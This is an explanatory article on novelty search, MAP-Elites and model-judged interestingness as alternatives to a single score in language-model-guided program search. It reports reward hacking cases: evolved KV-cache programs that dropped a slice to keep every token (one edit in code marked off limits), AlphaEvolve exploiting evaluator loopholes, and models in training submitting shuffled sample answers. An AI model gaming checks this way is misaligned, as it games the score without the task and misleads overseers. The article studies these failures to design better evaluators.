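# Novelty, quality-diversity and model-judged interestingness as rewards for program search

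## Program search and three alternatives to a single score

In program search, a computer generates programs, runs and scores each one, and builds new programs from those it keeps. For decades the new programs came from random edits, most of which did nothing useful or broke the code. In the early 2020s researchers began using large language models to make the edits, because a model can read a program and propose a change that still runs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics. Its successor at Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports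 tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on it in several.

Program search systems usually use a single score to guide the search. Three other signals can supplement or replace it. Novelty is a program's distance from earlier programs. Quality-diversity is search for a set of programs that differ in kind and are each good of their kind. An interestingness judge is a language model that researchers ask whether a program, task or finding is new and worthwhile. All three help a search that has got stuck, but it is less clear whether they also make cheating harder.

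### The loop

Suppose the task is to find a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. In this example from Georgiev and colleagues, one might search among programs that build graphs instead of among graphs because many good graphs have a short description as code.

1. Choose a parent. The search draws a program from its archive, the store of earlier programs, and usually favours high scorers.
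2. Rewrite it. A prompt gives the language model the task, the parent, perhaps a few other archived programs with their scores, and the rules for edits. The model replies with code to swap in.
3. Run the child, which builds a graph.
4. Score it. The evaluator counts the edges and subtracts a penalty for every triangle or four-cycle.
5. Store it. The child enters the archive with its score and, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes for AlphaEvolve's database, weaker or more redundant programs drop out when space runs short.

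A run repeats this loop hundreds or thousands of times. People define the loop in advance, and the language model performs only the second step. *AgentDiscover* (2026) contrasts this with newer systems in which a coding agent reads the record of earlier attempts and decides what to try next, so the agent does much of the selecting by its own judgement.

Most of the programs a run produces are not ancestors of its best program. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four search frameworks and 16 tasks. They traced the best program of each run back to its starting point, and the median chain of parents was six long on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming-contest ones. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. This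 repetition is an obvious reason to try rewarding novelty.

The archive may be unnecessary. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent sampling, which asks the model for a new program each time without keeping an archive, can often match evolutionary search while using a fraction of the tokens. A gain attributed to an archive method is therefore weak evidence for that method until someone has compared it with independent sampling.

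### Two ways a score can fail

An evaluator measures a proxy, or stand-in, for what its designer wants. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy without serving the goal. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour in programming, uses the more common name, reward hacking, and defines it as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. An exploit is a program, or part of one, that earns a high score this way. The problem is older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al.) collects cases from evolutionary computing and compares them to stories in which a genie takes wishes too literally.

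An exploit can be very small. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve, an open-source engine that resembles AlphaEvolve, to write rules for shrinking a language model's KV cache, the memory that holds data about every token of a prompt. Each candidate program rates the tokens and returns the positions of the *k* tokens worth keeping. The evaluator then tests how well the language model answers questions with only those tokens left. The last line of an honest candidate moves the *k* best positions to the end of a list and takes the last *k* entries. In two runs an edit lost the end of that line:

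```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # keeps k tokens
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # keeps every token
```

The evaluator never checked the length of the list. With the second version it deleted nothing, so the language model answered as well as it does with a full cache, and the program scored 95.6. A comparable run that kept to the limit had reached at most 73.4. When Poudel and colleagues restored the slice and tested the two programs with 88% of the cache removed, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The fix was a one-line check that the number of positions returned equals the number allowed. In a longer run the same slice disappeared again, from a part of the file that comments had marked as off limits, and the result displaced a compliant program with a score of 90.7.

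This can happen even if the model isn't trying to cheat. A careless edit that raises the score has the same effect, because selection depends only on the score. Evaluators written by mathematicians have loopholes too. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in their problem set-ups. One kind arose when a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, but the evaluator checked it only at discrete points. A function can pass such a test and still fall below zero between the points.

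A milder failure is overfitting, in which a program does the task but does it well only on the tests used to score it during the search. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs from 30 pairings of a run with a contest problem, using hidden tests. Two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a framework's public score rose while its hidden-test result fell by 1,610 rating points.

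A score can also mislead a search when no program is gaming it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart achieves nothing and the way out begins with pushing them together. An objective is deceptive when steady increases in it lead away from the solution, as when a robot scored by its closeness to a maze's exit drives into a dead end. In such cases, a loop that keeps only high scorers discards the stepping stones it needs, which are programs that are not the best now but from which a better one later descends.

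Sometimes a better score is enough. In one geometry problem, Georgiev and colleagues scored arrangements of cylinders by a continuous function of the distances between them rather than by the number that touched. A count gives no credit for cylinders that nearly touch, and the search went faster and further with the continuous score. But Lehman and Stanley argue that for ambitious goals, nobody can identify the right intermediate steps in advance, so nobody can write a score that rewards them.

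A score is deceptive when it undervalues stepping stones, the programs that will lead to better ones. Gaming is a different fault, in which an exploit scores too high for what it does. Protecting low-scoring programs helps with stepping stones, but there is no general reason to expect it to help with exploits.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to drop the score. Their algorithm, novelty search, breeds from whichever individuals behave least like their predecessors, and consults the goal only to know when to stop. It needs a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers measured while the program runs, and a distance between such lists. The novelty of a program *x* is its mean distance to its *k* nearest neighbours. In the notation of *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), lightly simplified:

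$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}\big(b(x),\, b(v_i)\big)$$

Here *b*(*x*) is the behaviour of *x*, and *v*₁ to *v*ₖ are the programs in the archive and the current population whose behaviour is closest to *b*(*x*). A program whose novelty exceeds a set threshold enters the archive permanently.

For example, programs that compress text files could be described by their running time in seconds and their memory use in tens of megabytes. The archive holds four programs, at (4, 2), (8, 5), (1, 1) and (10, 13). A new program that runs for 4 seconds and uses 50 megabytes is at (4, 5), and its distances to the four are 3, 4, 5 and 10. With *k* = 3, only the three nearest count, so its novelty is (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4. If this is above the threshold, the program enters the archive. The next program that behaves the same way then has its nearest neighbours at distances 0, 3 and 4, and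 a novelty of only 2.3. Adding a program to the archive therefore reduces the reward for repeating its behaviour, which does not happen with an ordinary score.

This calculation does not include how well the files compress. If the new program idled until 30 seconds had passed, its novelty would jump to about 23, and a longer pause would raise it further. Lehman and Stanley answer the worry that novelty search might wander forever through worthless behaviour by arguing that the task limits what can happen, as when physics and a walking robot's own body limit where it can end up. They recommend the method for domains with such constraints and with an intuitive description of behaviour. The argument is good for robots, but running time has no such limit unless someone imposes one, and programs in general can differ in endless ways that nobody cares about.

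So the choice of descriptor matters a great deal. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the subjectivity of the behaviour function limits what novelty search can achieve. Comparing the text of programs avoids the need to choose a behaviour, but a search can then score as novel by rewording the same algorithm. Lehman and Stanley themselves called novelty a "proxy for stepping stones", so a search may be able to game it.

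### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity uses a score again, but only to compare programs that behave similarly. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites (multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites), from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It divides the space of behaviour descriptors into regions called cells and keeps the best program found so far in each cell, called the elite.

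1. Choose a score and a few features of interest, and cut the range of each feature into intervals. The intervals form a grid of cells.
2. Generate some random programs, measure each one's features and score, and put it in the cell where its features fall. If several land in one cell, keep the best.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its elite.
4. Run the copy and measure its features and score.
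5. If its cell is empty, put it there. If it scores strictly higher than the occupant, let it replace the occupant, and discard the loser. Otherwise discard the copy.
6. Go back to step 3 until time or money runs out.

We can use the text compressors as an example again, scoring each program by the percentage by which it shrinks a set of files. Splitting running time at 5 seconds and memory at 60 megabytes gives a two-by-two grid, and all four cells start empty.

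| Program | Time and memory | Score | Cell | Occupant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 s, 50 MB | 40 | fast, small | none | A enters |
| B | 8 s, 50 MB | 35 | slow, small | none | B enters |
| C | 3 s, 20 MB | 46 | fast, small | A, with 40 | C replaces A |
| D | 2 s, 40 MB | 44 | fast, small | C, with 46 | the search rejects D |

The search discards D, which scored 44, and keeps B, which scored 35, because B and D never compete. B may turn out to be a stepping stone, and in the next round it has the same chance as C of becoming a parent. The two large-memory cells are empty and may never be filled.

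The grid also limits how much novelty a program can gain by pausing, because a program that idles for 30 seconds and one that idles for 300 fall into the same slow cell. Pausing can still help a program, though. A copy of C that waits for six seconds would score 46 and evict B, and the archive would then hold the same algorithm twice, labelled as two different kinds.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to judge whether patterns of interest appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The features were each network's connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a variant of novelty search or random sampling did. Its single best network also outperformed that of the ordinary algorithm, which selected only for performance. The ancestries of four elites they traced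 often crossed many distant cells, as one would expect if poor networks of one kind served as stepping stones to good networks of another. They presented these results as preliminary.

### The interestingness judge

Both methods leave a person to decide in advance which differences count. A language model can take over that decision if it is given a candidate and some of what the search has already found, then asked whether the candidate is worth adding. The model might well reject the idling compressor, which a distance formula cannot do, because the model can read the code and has learned something about what programmers consider trivial. But the measure is now a model's opinion, and nobody can write down the criteria a candidate must meet. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable queries to cheap language models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna,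 Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour and argue that large pretrained models have not removed the old gap between what an objective literally rewards and what its designers intended, and can widen it.

### Where a signal enters the loop

What a program gains by gaming one of these signals depends on what the signal decides. There are five places where it can enter.

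A measure can be the reward itself, as in novelty search, where a program needs only a high value to be selected. It can also assign programs to cells, as features do in MAP-Elites. Those features determine which occupant a new program has to beat but don't rank the programs, so a new program benefits from landing in a cell with a weak occupant.

It can filter child programs. ShinkaEvolve, one of the frameworks that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, rejects candidates that are not novel enough. In Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent reads each candidate and rejects those that exploit the evaluation function. A filter only determines which programs are admitted, and the ordinary score still determines how they fare afterward.

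The signal can also weight parents, raising or lowering a program's chance of being copied. In Poudel and colleagues' runs, the weight was 0.7 score and 0.3 recency, and one could add novelty in the same way. An inflated value matters for longer here, because each extra child can inherit whatever inflated it. The signal can also choose tasks. In OMNI, a language model picks which task is interesting enough for an agent to learn next. A mistake in that choice affects what every later score measures.

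The word "reward" covers two different mechanisms. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm uses the score to adjust the weights of the model that writes the programs (the numbers that determine its output), so that programs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In an archive, the score only decides which programs survive and which ones the model sees in its next prompt, and the weights don't change. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, draw a similar line between updating a model and updating the structure around it, and describe the second as usually faster and easier to reverse.

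*Frontis-MA1* (2026), on a model trained for machine-learning engineering, has both. During training, smaller models learned to shuffle the sample answer file that came with a task and submit it. The developers then had another language model inspect each program before it ran, and gave a reward of −0.5 wherever it detected such a hack. Because that penalty changes the model's weights, it can discourage a behavior across many tasks, but a hack that the inspector misses can also become a general behavior. The project also has a search with a database of programs, where those with a positive stored reward are eligible to be improved or combined with others, and the rest go to debugging.

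Most program search with language models relies on selection, so an exploit in the archive is a piece of text that researchers can find and delete, along with its descendants, without leaving the model any worse. During the run, however, the exploit can spread quickly because the model is repeatedly shown it as an example of success.

Each alternative to a single score could remove a target for gaming or add one. Suppose the evaluator of the text compressors doesn't check that the files can be restored. A program that outputs an empty file then scores 100. Under a single score, it immediately becomes the favoured parent. In the grid, it takes one cell and working compressors hold the others, which is the argument that diversity removes the target. But a version with a pause takes the slow cell, a version that uses extra memory takes another, and novelty rewards each of these variations. An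 interestingness judge might recognise the cheat, or might rate the program highly for reaching 100%.

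## Novelty search in a maze

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a deceptive task, in which a simulated robot had to drive through a maze.

### The robot and the two maps

The robot has six rangefinders, which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions, and four radar sensors, which indicate roughly where the goal is. A neural network converts these readings into two forces, one that turns the robot and one that propels it. The search has to find a network that drives the robot to the goal within a fixed time. The search loop is the same as for programs written as text.

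The new networks came from an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with very small networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation, so complicated networks appear only later in a run. Lehman and Stanley kept NEAT's settings fixed and changed only the score used to select which networks had offspring. In some runs, this was a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal when time ran out. In others, it was novelty, with the robot's final position as the behaviour descriptor. A network scored well on novelty if its robot stopped where few robots had stopped before, whatever route it took. As a control, they also ran NEAT with random selection.

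The medium map has dead ends close to the goal, and the robot must take a harder, weaving path to get past them. On the hard map, the robot must pass through places with a much lower score before reaching the goal. Lehman and Stanley also tested the hard map with two walls removed, so that the robot could leave the maze. Each evaluation in the table is one attempt by one robot.

| Map | Basis of selection | Runs solved | Mean evaluations to a solution |
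|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | distance score | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | random | 21 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | distance score | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Hard | random | 4 of 40 | not given |
| Hard, two walls removed | distance score | 2 of 100 | not given |
| Hard, two walls removed | novelty | 5 of 100 | not given |

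On the enclosed hard map, selecting by distance was no better than selecting at random. (Lehman and Stanley give the distance score four successes rather than three in a later passage, which doesn't affect this conclusion.) Robots selected by distance clustered in the dead ends. Under novelty search, finishing in a dead end stopped earning a high score once enough robots had finished there, so the final positions spread fairly evenly over the maze until a robot happened to reach the goal.

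Novelty search also did better in a harder task, in which a two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. The descriptor recorded the robot's position every second, because walking is a pattern of movement over time. Robots controlled by networks from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average over 50 runs, compared with 2.88 metres for those controlled by networks selected for distance.

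### What the walls were doing

Removing two walls cut novelty search's successes from 39 in 40 runs to 5 in 100. A robot could now drive out of the maze and stop in the empty area beyond, and the next robot could be new by driving off at a slightly different angle. Neither had to learn to get round walls. In the enclosed maze, the remaining unvisited places took some navigation to reach, so reaching a new one required skill. Lehman and Stanley point out that the distance score did no better on the open map, which is a fair defence of novelty search against that alternative, but novelty search's success in the enclosed maze had depended on the walls.

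Their other tests suggest that novelty search doesn't need a small behaviour space. They recorded each robot's position 200 times per attempt, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the enclosed hard maze with no significant loss of speed. They explain this by the order in which NEAT searches. NEAT starts with simple networks, and erratic wandering generally takes a complicated one, so simpler and more regular behaviour comes first. A language model can write a complicated program on its first attempt, so program search that uses one can't count on the same ordering.

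They also made the descriptor coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all final positions in one square as the same. Even with only 16 squares, novelty search solved the maze in about 117,000 evaluations on average. It did much worse, with 11 successes in 40 runs, when they used the distance score as the descriptor. Two robots at the same distance from the goal then look identical even if one is in a dead end and the other is in the corridor that leads out, so once robots have visited the dead end, reaching the corridor no longer counts as new.

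So a descriptor can fail by separating behaviours whose differences don't matter, as on the open map, or by merging a stepping stone with a dead end. Its size doesn't reliably predict either fault. Whoever chooses the descriptor needs some idea of which differences matter for the task, and this is part of the knowledge novelty search was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Minimal criteria

For tasks that have no natural walls, Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal-criteria novelty search, which rewards novelty only among individuals that pass a pass-or-fail test set by the designer. On the open map, the test might be that the robot finishes inside the maze's original outline. The method is modeled on natural evolution, which can be seen as a search for new ways to meet a single requirement, surviving long enough to reproduce. In two maze experiments, it found solutions more consistently than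 plain novelty search or selection by score.

The criterion brings back part of the objective in a weaker form. An exploit can keep earning more reward by raising a score, but meeting a pass/fail criterion only makes a program eligible for the novelty reward. The criterion removes worthless programs but does not ensure that the differences among the rest are useful. In the text-compression example, a sensible criterion would be that every file can be restored exactly. A program that outputs an empty file would fail, but a working compressor that idles for 30 seconds would pass and collect the full reward for its unusual running time.

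It is hard to decide how strict the criterion should be. A strict criterion discards stepping stones, as an ordinary score does, and gives the search no guidance until something passes it. A lax one leaves most of the empty space open. *Evolving Genetic Programming Classifiers with Novelty Search* describes a variant for programs that sort data into classes, in which a standard objective function constrains the search and biases it towards programs that perform well. This is practical, but it makes the search depend again on the quality of the objective function.

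### MAP-Elites on a hundred mazes

A result from two hand-drawn maps might depend on those maps. Feiden and Garcke (2023), in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, generated 100 mazes on a six-by-six grid, with the start and goal in opposite corners. An agent that failed to reach the goal within 72 steps got a reward based on its final distance from it, so dead ends were again traps. The task was to find weights for a small neural network with a fixed structure, and they ran each method six times on every maze.

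Feiden and Garcke compared three families of method. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts one network by following the reward, with some randomness to encourage exploration. An evolution strategy tries many small random changes to a network, then moves its weights in the direction that scored best on reward, novelty or both. The third family keeps archives of networks and includes MAP-Elites and Voronoi-Elites, a variant without a grid. Voronoi-Elites holds up to 72 networks. When a new one takes the archive over that limit, the algorithm finds the two networks closest in behaviour and deletes the one with the lower score. Every 20 generations it repeats this step until 20 networks remain, which Feiden and Garcke call an extinction event.

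| Method | Mazes with a solution at the end | Mazes with a solution at any point |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 16.3% | 18.3% |
| Evolution strategy, reward only | 17.7% | 60% |
| Evolution strategy, novelty only | 19.7% | 64.2% |
| Evolution strategy, reward and novelty | 21.9% | 63.5% |
| MAP-Elites, three descriptors | 86.8% to 87.8% | the same |
| Voronoi-Elites, four descriptors | 89.5% to 94.2% | the same |

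The archive methods won by a wide margin, but the last column suggests that diversity may explain less of that margin than it appears to. The evolution strategies found a solution in about 60% of the mazes but lost it in most of those, because they kept changing the network that had succeeded. An archive keeps such a network automatically. Counting every solution found during the search reduces MAP-Elites' lead over the novelty-only strategy from about 67 percentage points to 23. The comparison also lacks an ordinary genetic algorithm that mutates networks in the same way and keeps only the highest scorers, so it can't separate the effect of keeping diverse networks from the effect of keeping any networks at all.

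Feiden and Garcke also criticise the usual measure of success in this field, the QD score. It adds up the scores of all the elites in an archive, so it rises when the search fills more cells or finds better elites for them. In their experiments it did not predict which methods would solve mazes. MAP-Elites had its lowest QD score when the descriptor was the agent's last position and its highest when the descriptor was the main direction of travel in each fifth of the journey, yet it solved 86.8% of the mazes with each descriptor. Three versions of Voronoi-Elites had QD scores between that low and high, and all three solved more mazes than MAP-Elites did with either descriptor.

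The reason is the choice of descriptors. If cells are places in the maze, most of them are far from the goal, and their elites must have low scores however good the search is. If cells are patterns of direction, many elites can end near the goal by different routes, which raises the total. A designer can therefore raise the QD score by redefining the cells, without making the search any better at finding a solution. In program search, a high QD score is evidence about the archive as a collection. Testing whether the archive helped the search get past a deceptive objective requires a separate measure, such as the share of runs that solve the task.

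### Whether novelty leaves anything to game

Novelty search ignores the score when it chooses parents, so gaming the score gives a program no advantage in selection. But a final check is still needed at the end of the run to determine which program solved the task. If that check has a loophole, novelty search may happen to find a program that exploits it and return that program as the solution.

The larger problem is that the descriptor, like any other measurement, can be gamed. Once the score is dropped, programs can game the descriptor instead, by being different in whatever it records. The robots that drove off into empty space did this by reaching final positions that were new, as required, but that nobody wanted.

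*Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (Jundt and Helmuth, 2019) found the same thing in program search. It used genetic programming, which evolves programs by random edits, on beginner programming exercises such as replacing the spaces in a text with line breaks. Each program's descriptor was the list of its outputs on 100 or more test inputs. Novelty search alone solved only two of the nine exercises, one of them in a single run out of 100, while ordinary selection by total error solved six. Jundt and Helmuth write that there are "too many ways to be novel without being good". A program can be wrong on a hundred inputs in an enormous number of ways, and novelty search rewards each of them the first time it appears.

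The exception was a yes-or-no exercise, deciding whether one list is the mirror image of another. Novelty search solved it in 72 of 100 runs, compared with 45 for selection by total error. Each test has only two possible outputs, which leaves less room for pointless variety. But novelty search never solved the other yes-or-no exercise, which compares the lengths of strings, so having few possible outputs doesn't guarantee success.

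Jundt and Helmuth then combined novelty with correctness. They started from lexicase selection, which picks a parent by taking the tests in random order and, at each test, discarding every program that does not match the best result on it. They added a second entry for each test, which favours the programs whose output on that test is rarest. This means a wrong answer can help a program get selected when most other programs are right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs correctly answer "yes" to a test and the other 100 answer "no". If the entry for correctness comes up first, the 900 survive, but if the entry for rarity comes up first, only the 100 survive.

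In runs of 1,000 generations, the combined method nevertheless beat plain lexicase selection significantly on five of ten exercises and lost on one. On the string-length exercise it succeeded in 39 runs out of 100, against 9 for plain lexicase selection. Its programs also passed hidden tests more reliably on five exercises and less reliably on one. Jundt and Helmuth suspect that plain lexicase selection favours programs that memorise the answers to awkward test cases, and that adding novelty rewards this less often because each correctness test comes up early only half as often. They had not tested this explanation, but if it is right, novelty made memorisation less rewarding even though it also created another way to gain unearned reward.

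A designer can prevent much of the pointless variety by basing the descriptor on the goal. *Searching for Novel Regression Functions*, by Martínez, Naredo and colleagues, does this for programs that have to fit a formula to data. For each data point, the descriptor records a 1 if the program's error is among roughly the lowest tenth in the population, and a 0 otherwise. All programs that do poorly on every point get the same row of zeros, so finding a new way to be wrong is no longer rewarded. The method did worse than average on easy problems and very well on hard ones. Martínez and colleagues remark that a descriptor takes as much care to design as an ordinary score. Their descriptor also has the weaknesses of the error it is built from. A program that had found a way to read the expected answers would get a row of ones, and would count as highly novel as long as few others had done the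 same.

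## MAP-Elites archives in AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve

Most systems that search for programs with a language model have kept the score and added an archive, so they are closer to MAP-Elites than to novelty search. The combination goes back to *Evolution through Large Models*, a 2022 paper by Lehman, Stanley and colleagues at OpenAI. A language model trained on code changes rewrote Python programs that each built a two-dimensional walking robot from masses and springs. The archive sorted the programs by the height, width and mass of their robots rather than by features of their code, and each cell kept the one whose robot travelled furthest.

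FunSearch (2023) grouped programs by their scores on each test input instead of using a grid. For example, a program that scores 5, 9 and 12 on three inputs goes into a different group from one that scores 7, 7 and 12, although both total 26. When FunSearch chose examples for the next prompt, it favoured high-scoring groups, and shorter programs within a group. It also ran several subpopulations, called islands, that evolved separately. It periodically emptied the weaker half of the islands and restarted each from a good program on a surviving one. Grouping programs by score means the designer doesn't have to invent a descriptor, but any fault in the score also affects the groups.

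AlphaEvolve (2025) combined ideas from MAP-Elites with islands. Georgiev and colleagues reproduce a comparison of AlphaEvolve with FunSearch. AlphaEvolve evolves files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved one function of up to 10 or 20 lines. It can also optimise several metrics at once instead of one, and needs only thousands of samples from a language model instead of millions. The white paper that introduced AlphaEvolve doesn't list the features that define the cells of its archive. When Georgiev and colleagues tested what affects AlphaEvolve's performance, they varied the number of parallel threads and the language model but not the archive. OpenEvolve is easier to examine because its code is public.

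### How OpenEvolve assigns a cell

In their search for KV cache policies, Poudel and colleagues used an archive in which each island had its own grid with two axes. One axis was the length of the source code, divided into ranges. The other was diversity, measured by the cosine distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces of code so that similar code gets similar lists. Cosine distance grows with the angle between two lists.

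1. OpenEvolve picks a parent on one island, favouring high scores and recent programs.
2. It writes a prompt with the parent and three to five other programs from the archive, some chosen for their scores and some for being unlike the rest.
3. The language model proposes an edit, and OpenEvolve applies it.
4. The evaluator tests the child on a small sample of the benchmark. Only a child that passes a threshold there goes on to a larger test.
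5. OpenEvolve computes the child's length and diversity to find its cell, where the usual MAP-Elites rule decides whether it stays.
6. Every so often, each island sends copies of some of its elites to the next island in a ring.

Both axes describe the program's text, so this archive rewards syntactic novelty. A long comment can move a program to another cell without changing its behavior. Two programs that behave very differently can also share a cell if their code is similar in length and wording.

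Poudel and colleagues report some evidence that variety of this kind may not lead to new ideas. Their best policy rates tokens with three signals, including how much attention a token's neighbours receive. They ran four searches of 500 iterations each from a starting program that used five other signals. The starting program's documentation listed all 17 available signals, including the three in the best policy, but no program in the 2,000 iterations used any of those three. The surviving programs were all weighted combinations of the starting program's signals.

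Changing the interface helped. Poudel and colleagues made the good signals required inputs to the part of the program that the model edits, and limited that part to the scoring formula. One run of 500 iterations then reached 90.1 with 83% of the cache removed, compared with 73.4 for the best earlier run of that length. This is only one run, and a stronger language model than the fairly small one used might have found the signals unaided. Still, the language model kept filling the archive with variations on one idea, though the archive had room for different programs throughout.

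### Descriptors that measure success

OpenEvolve's users can replace these axes with their own. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, did so in a search for quantum error-correcting codes. Such a code spreads *k* logical qubits, which hold the information, over *n* physical qubits. Its distance *d* is the smallest number of physical qubits on which an error can alter the information without any of the code's checks detecting it. A good code has a large *k* and a large *d* for its size, and a common figure of merit is

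$$\frac{k\,d^2}{n}$$

The gross code, a well-known code of this family, has *n* = 144, *k* = 12 and *d* = 12, which gives a figure of merit of 12.

A bivariate bicycle code is defined by the two dimensions of a lattice and two polynomials, *A* and *B*. The evolved programs took the dimensions as input and returned pairs of polynomials, so one program could propose codes of many sizes. In the first campaigns, the archive sorted programs by the number of lattices on which each found codes with *k* of at least 8, and by the total number of such codes it found. This was meant to stop the search from settling on a program that worked on only one lattice.

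These two counts rise as a program gets better at producing codes with a large *k*, so the grid sorts programs by a kind of success. Height and mass, by contrast, don't measure how well a robot walks. The grid still keeps programs that find few such codes, which a single ranking by *k* might discard. But it has no axis for distance, so a program that finds a few high-distance codes goes in the same cell as one that finds equally few poor codes on as many lattices.

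The search initially converged on a family of codes that does well on both counts but is useless. These codes have *A* = *B*, which allows a very large *k*, but Cruz-Benito and colleagues prove that their distance is always exactly 2. The distance should have ruled them out, but computing it exactly takes too long to do for every candidate, so the early campaigns used a randomised method called BP-OSD. It looks for small undetectable errors and reports the smallest one it finds, so its estimate is too high if it misses the smallest one that exists.

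The table shows how that affects the figure of merit. The estimates come from 150,000 trials, far more than each code was given during the search, and the last two columns follow from the formula.

| Code | *k* | Estimated *d* | Exact *d* | Merit with estimate | True merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross code, *n* = 144 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| *A* = *B*, *n* = 144 | 32 | 14 | 2 | 43.6 | 0.9 |
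| *A* and *B* in separate variables, *n* = 360 | 40 | 24 | 2 | 64 | 0.4 |

Cruz-Benito and colleagues had expected some trouble with low-distance codes, so they added a filter. It treated a distance estimate as fully reliable if *d*/√*n* was at most 1.3 and rejected it at 2.0 or more. The filter calculated this ratio from the same estimate it was supposed to check, so the third code passed with a ratio of 24/√360, or about 1.26, although its true ratio is about 0.11.

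Because the distance was so unreliable, the score mostly measured *k*, as the descriptors did. Cruz-Benito and colleagues call the result an "effectively *k*-only objective". In a separate experiment, they ran an ordinary genetic algorithm that made random edits to the same kind of program and had no information about distance. The *k* values of its best codes summed to 1,037 over eight lattices, compared with 704 for the language model's search, but all of the genetic algorithm's best codes had a distance of at most 2.

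A program could also raise the second count by listing one code in several ways. During the search, the software discarded a pair of polynomials only if that exact pair had already appeared, but many different pairs describe the same code with its qubits relabelled. Of the 154 pairs that the first three campaigns contributed, 87 belonged to a family with separated variables, as in the last row of the table. These 87 pairs were only 12 distinct codes, all with a distance of 2 or 4.

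An exact solver identified each *A* = *B* code in under a second. Cruz-Benito and colleagues credit the solver, the filter and the language model, but not the archive, for the escape from this trap. The language model moved away from symmetric polynomials after they scored poorly.

The fourth campaign added exact distances to the loop and used new descriptors, the number of terms in the polynomials and the form of those terms, neither of which rises automatically with success. It found 45 further codes, including one with *n* = 288, *k* = 50 and *d* = 8. But it also searched a larger family of polynomials with newer language models and more random sampling. No experiment separated the effects of these changes, so it is unclear whether the new descriptors helped.

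Even when the distance was exact, a code could score well without being new. One code with *n* = 288, *k* = 24 and *d* = 12 had twice the gross code's *k* at the same distance, but it was two gross codes side by side. Its figure of merit, *kd*²/*n*, was correct and equal to the gross code's, because doubling both *k* and *n* leaves it unchanged. Cruz-Benito and colleagues caught the duplication with a separate test of whether the network of qubits and checks splits into unconnected parts.

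### Programs that kept every token

The first two KV cache exploits came from runs meant to increase diversity. Poudel and colleagues tested whether more islands, larger populations and a higher sampling temperature, which makes a language model's output more varied, would help the search leave its starting family. These were the four runs that never used the good signals. The scores below are for the full benchmark with 88% of the cache supposedly removed.

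| Run | Islands | Population | Temperature | Score at first | Score after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 400 | 0.7 | 28.9 | unaffected |
| 2 | 9 | 400 | 1.0 | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 400 | 1.2 | 20.6 | unaffected |
| 4 | 12 | 600 | 0.9 | 95.6 | 27.0 |

Two exploits in four runs are too few to show that the extra diversity encouraged them, but it clearly didn't prevent them.

The two programs' scores were suspiciously high. A model with its full cache scored 95.7, so the programs appeared to have discarded seven-eighths of the cache with almost no drop in score. Poudel and colleagues then checked which tokens the programs kept and traced the scores to the lost slice. A subtler exploit, such as keeping twice the permitted number of tokens, might have scored a plausible 90 and raised no suspicion.

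The larger test in step 4 did not protect against this, because such tests catch programs that have overfitted to the first sample, and a program that keeps the whole cache does well on any questions. Poudel and colleagues added the missing check on the number of tokens and classed a violation as invalid output instead of giving it a low score. That classification matters more in an archive than in a simple ranking. In MAP-Elites, a program with a terrible score can still enter an empty cell and become a parent, so a penalty alone might not keep an exploit out.

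The third exploit, in code marked as off limits, appeared in a much longer run with 1,500 iterations and 12 islands, which took about three weeks. At iteration 1073, the best program used all three good signals and scored 90.7 with 83% of the cache removed, about half a point below Poudel and colleagues' best policy. By iteration 1264, the best program used the exploit and scored 95.6.

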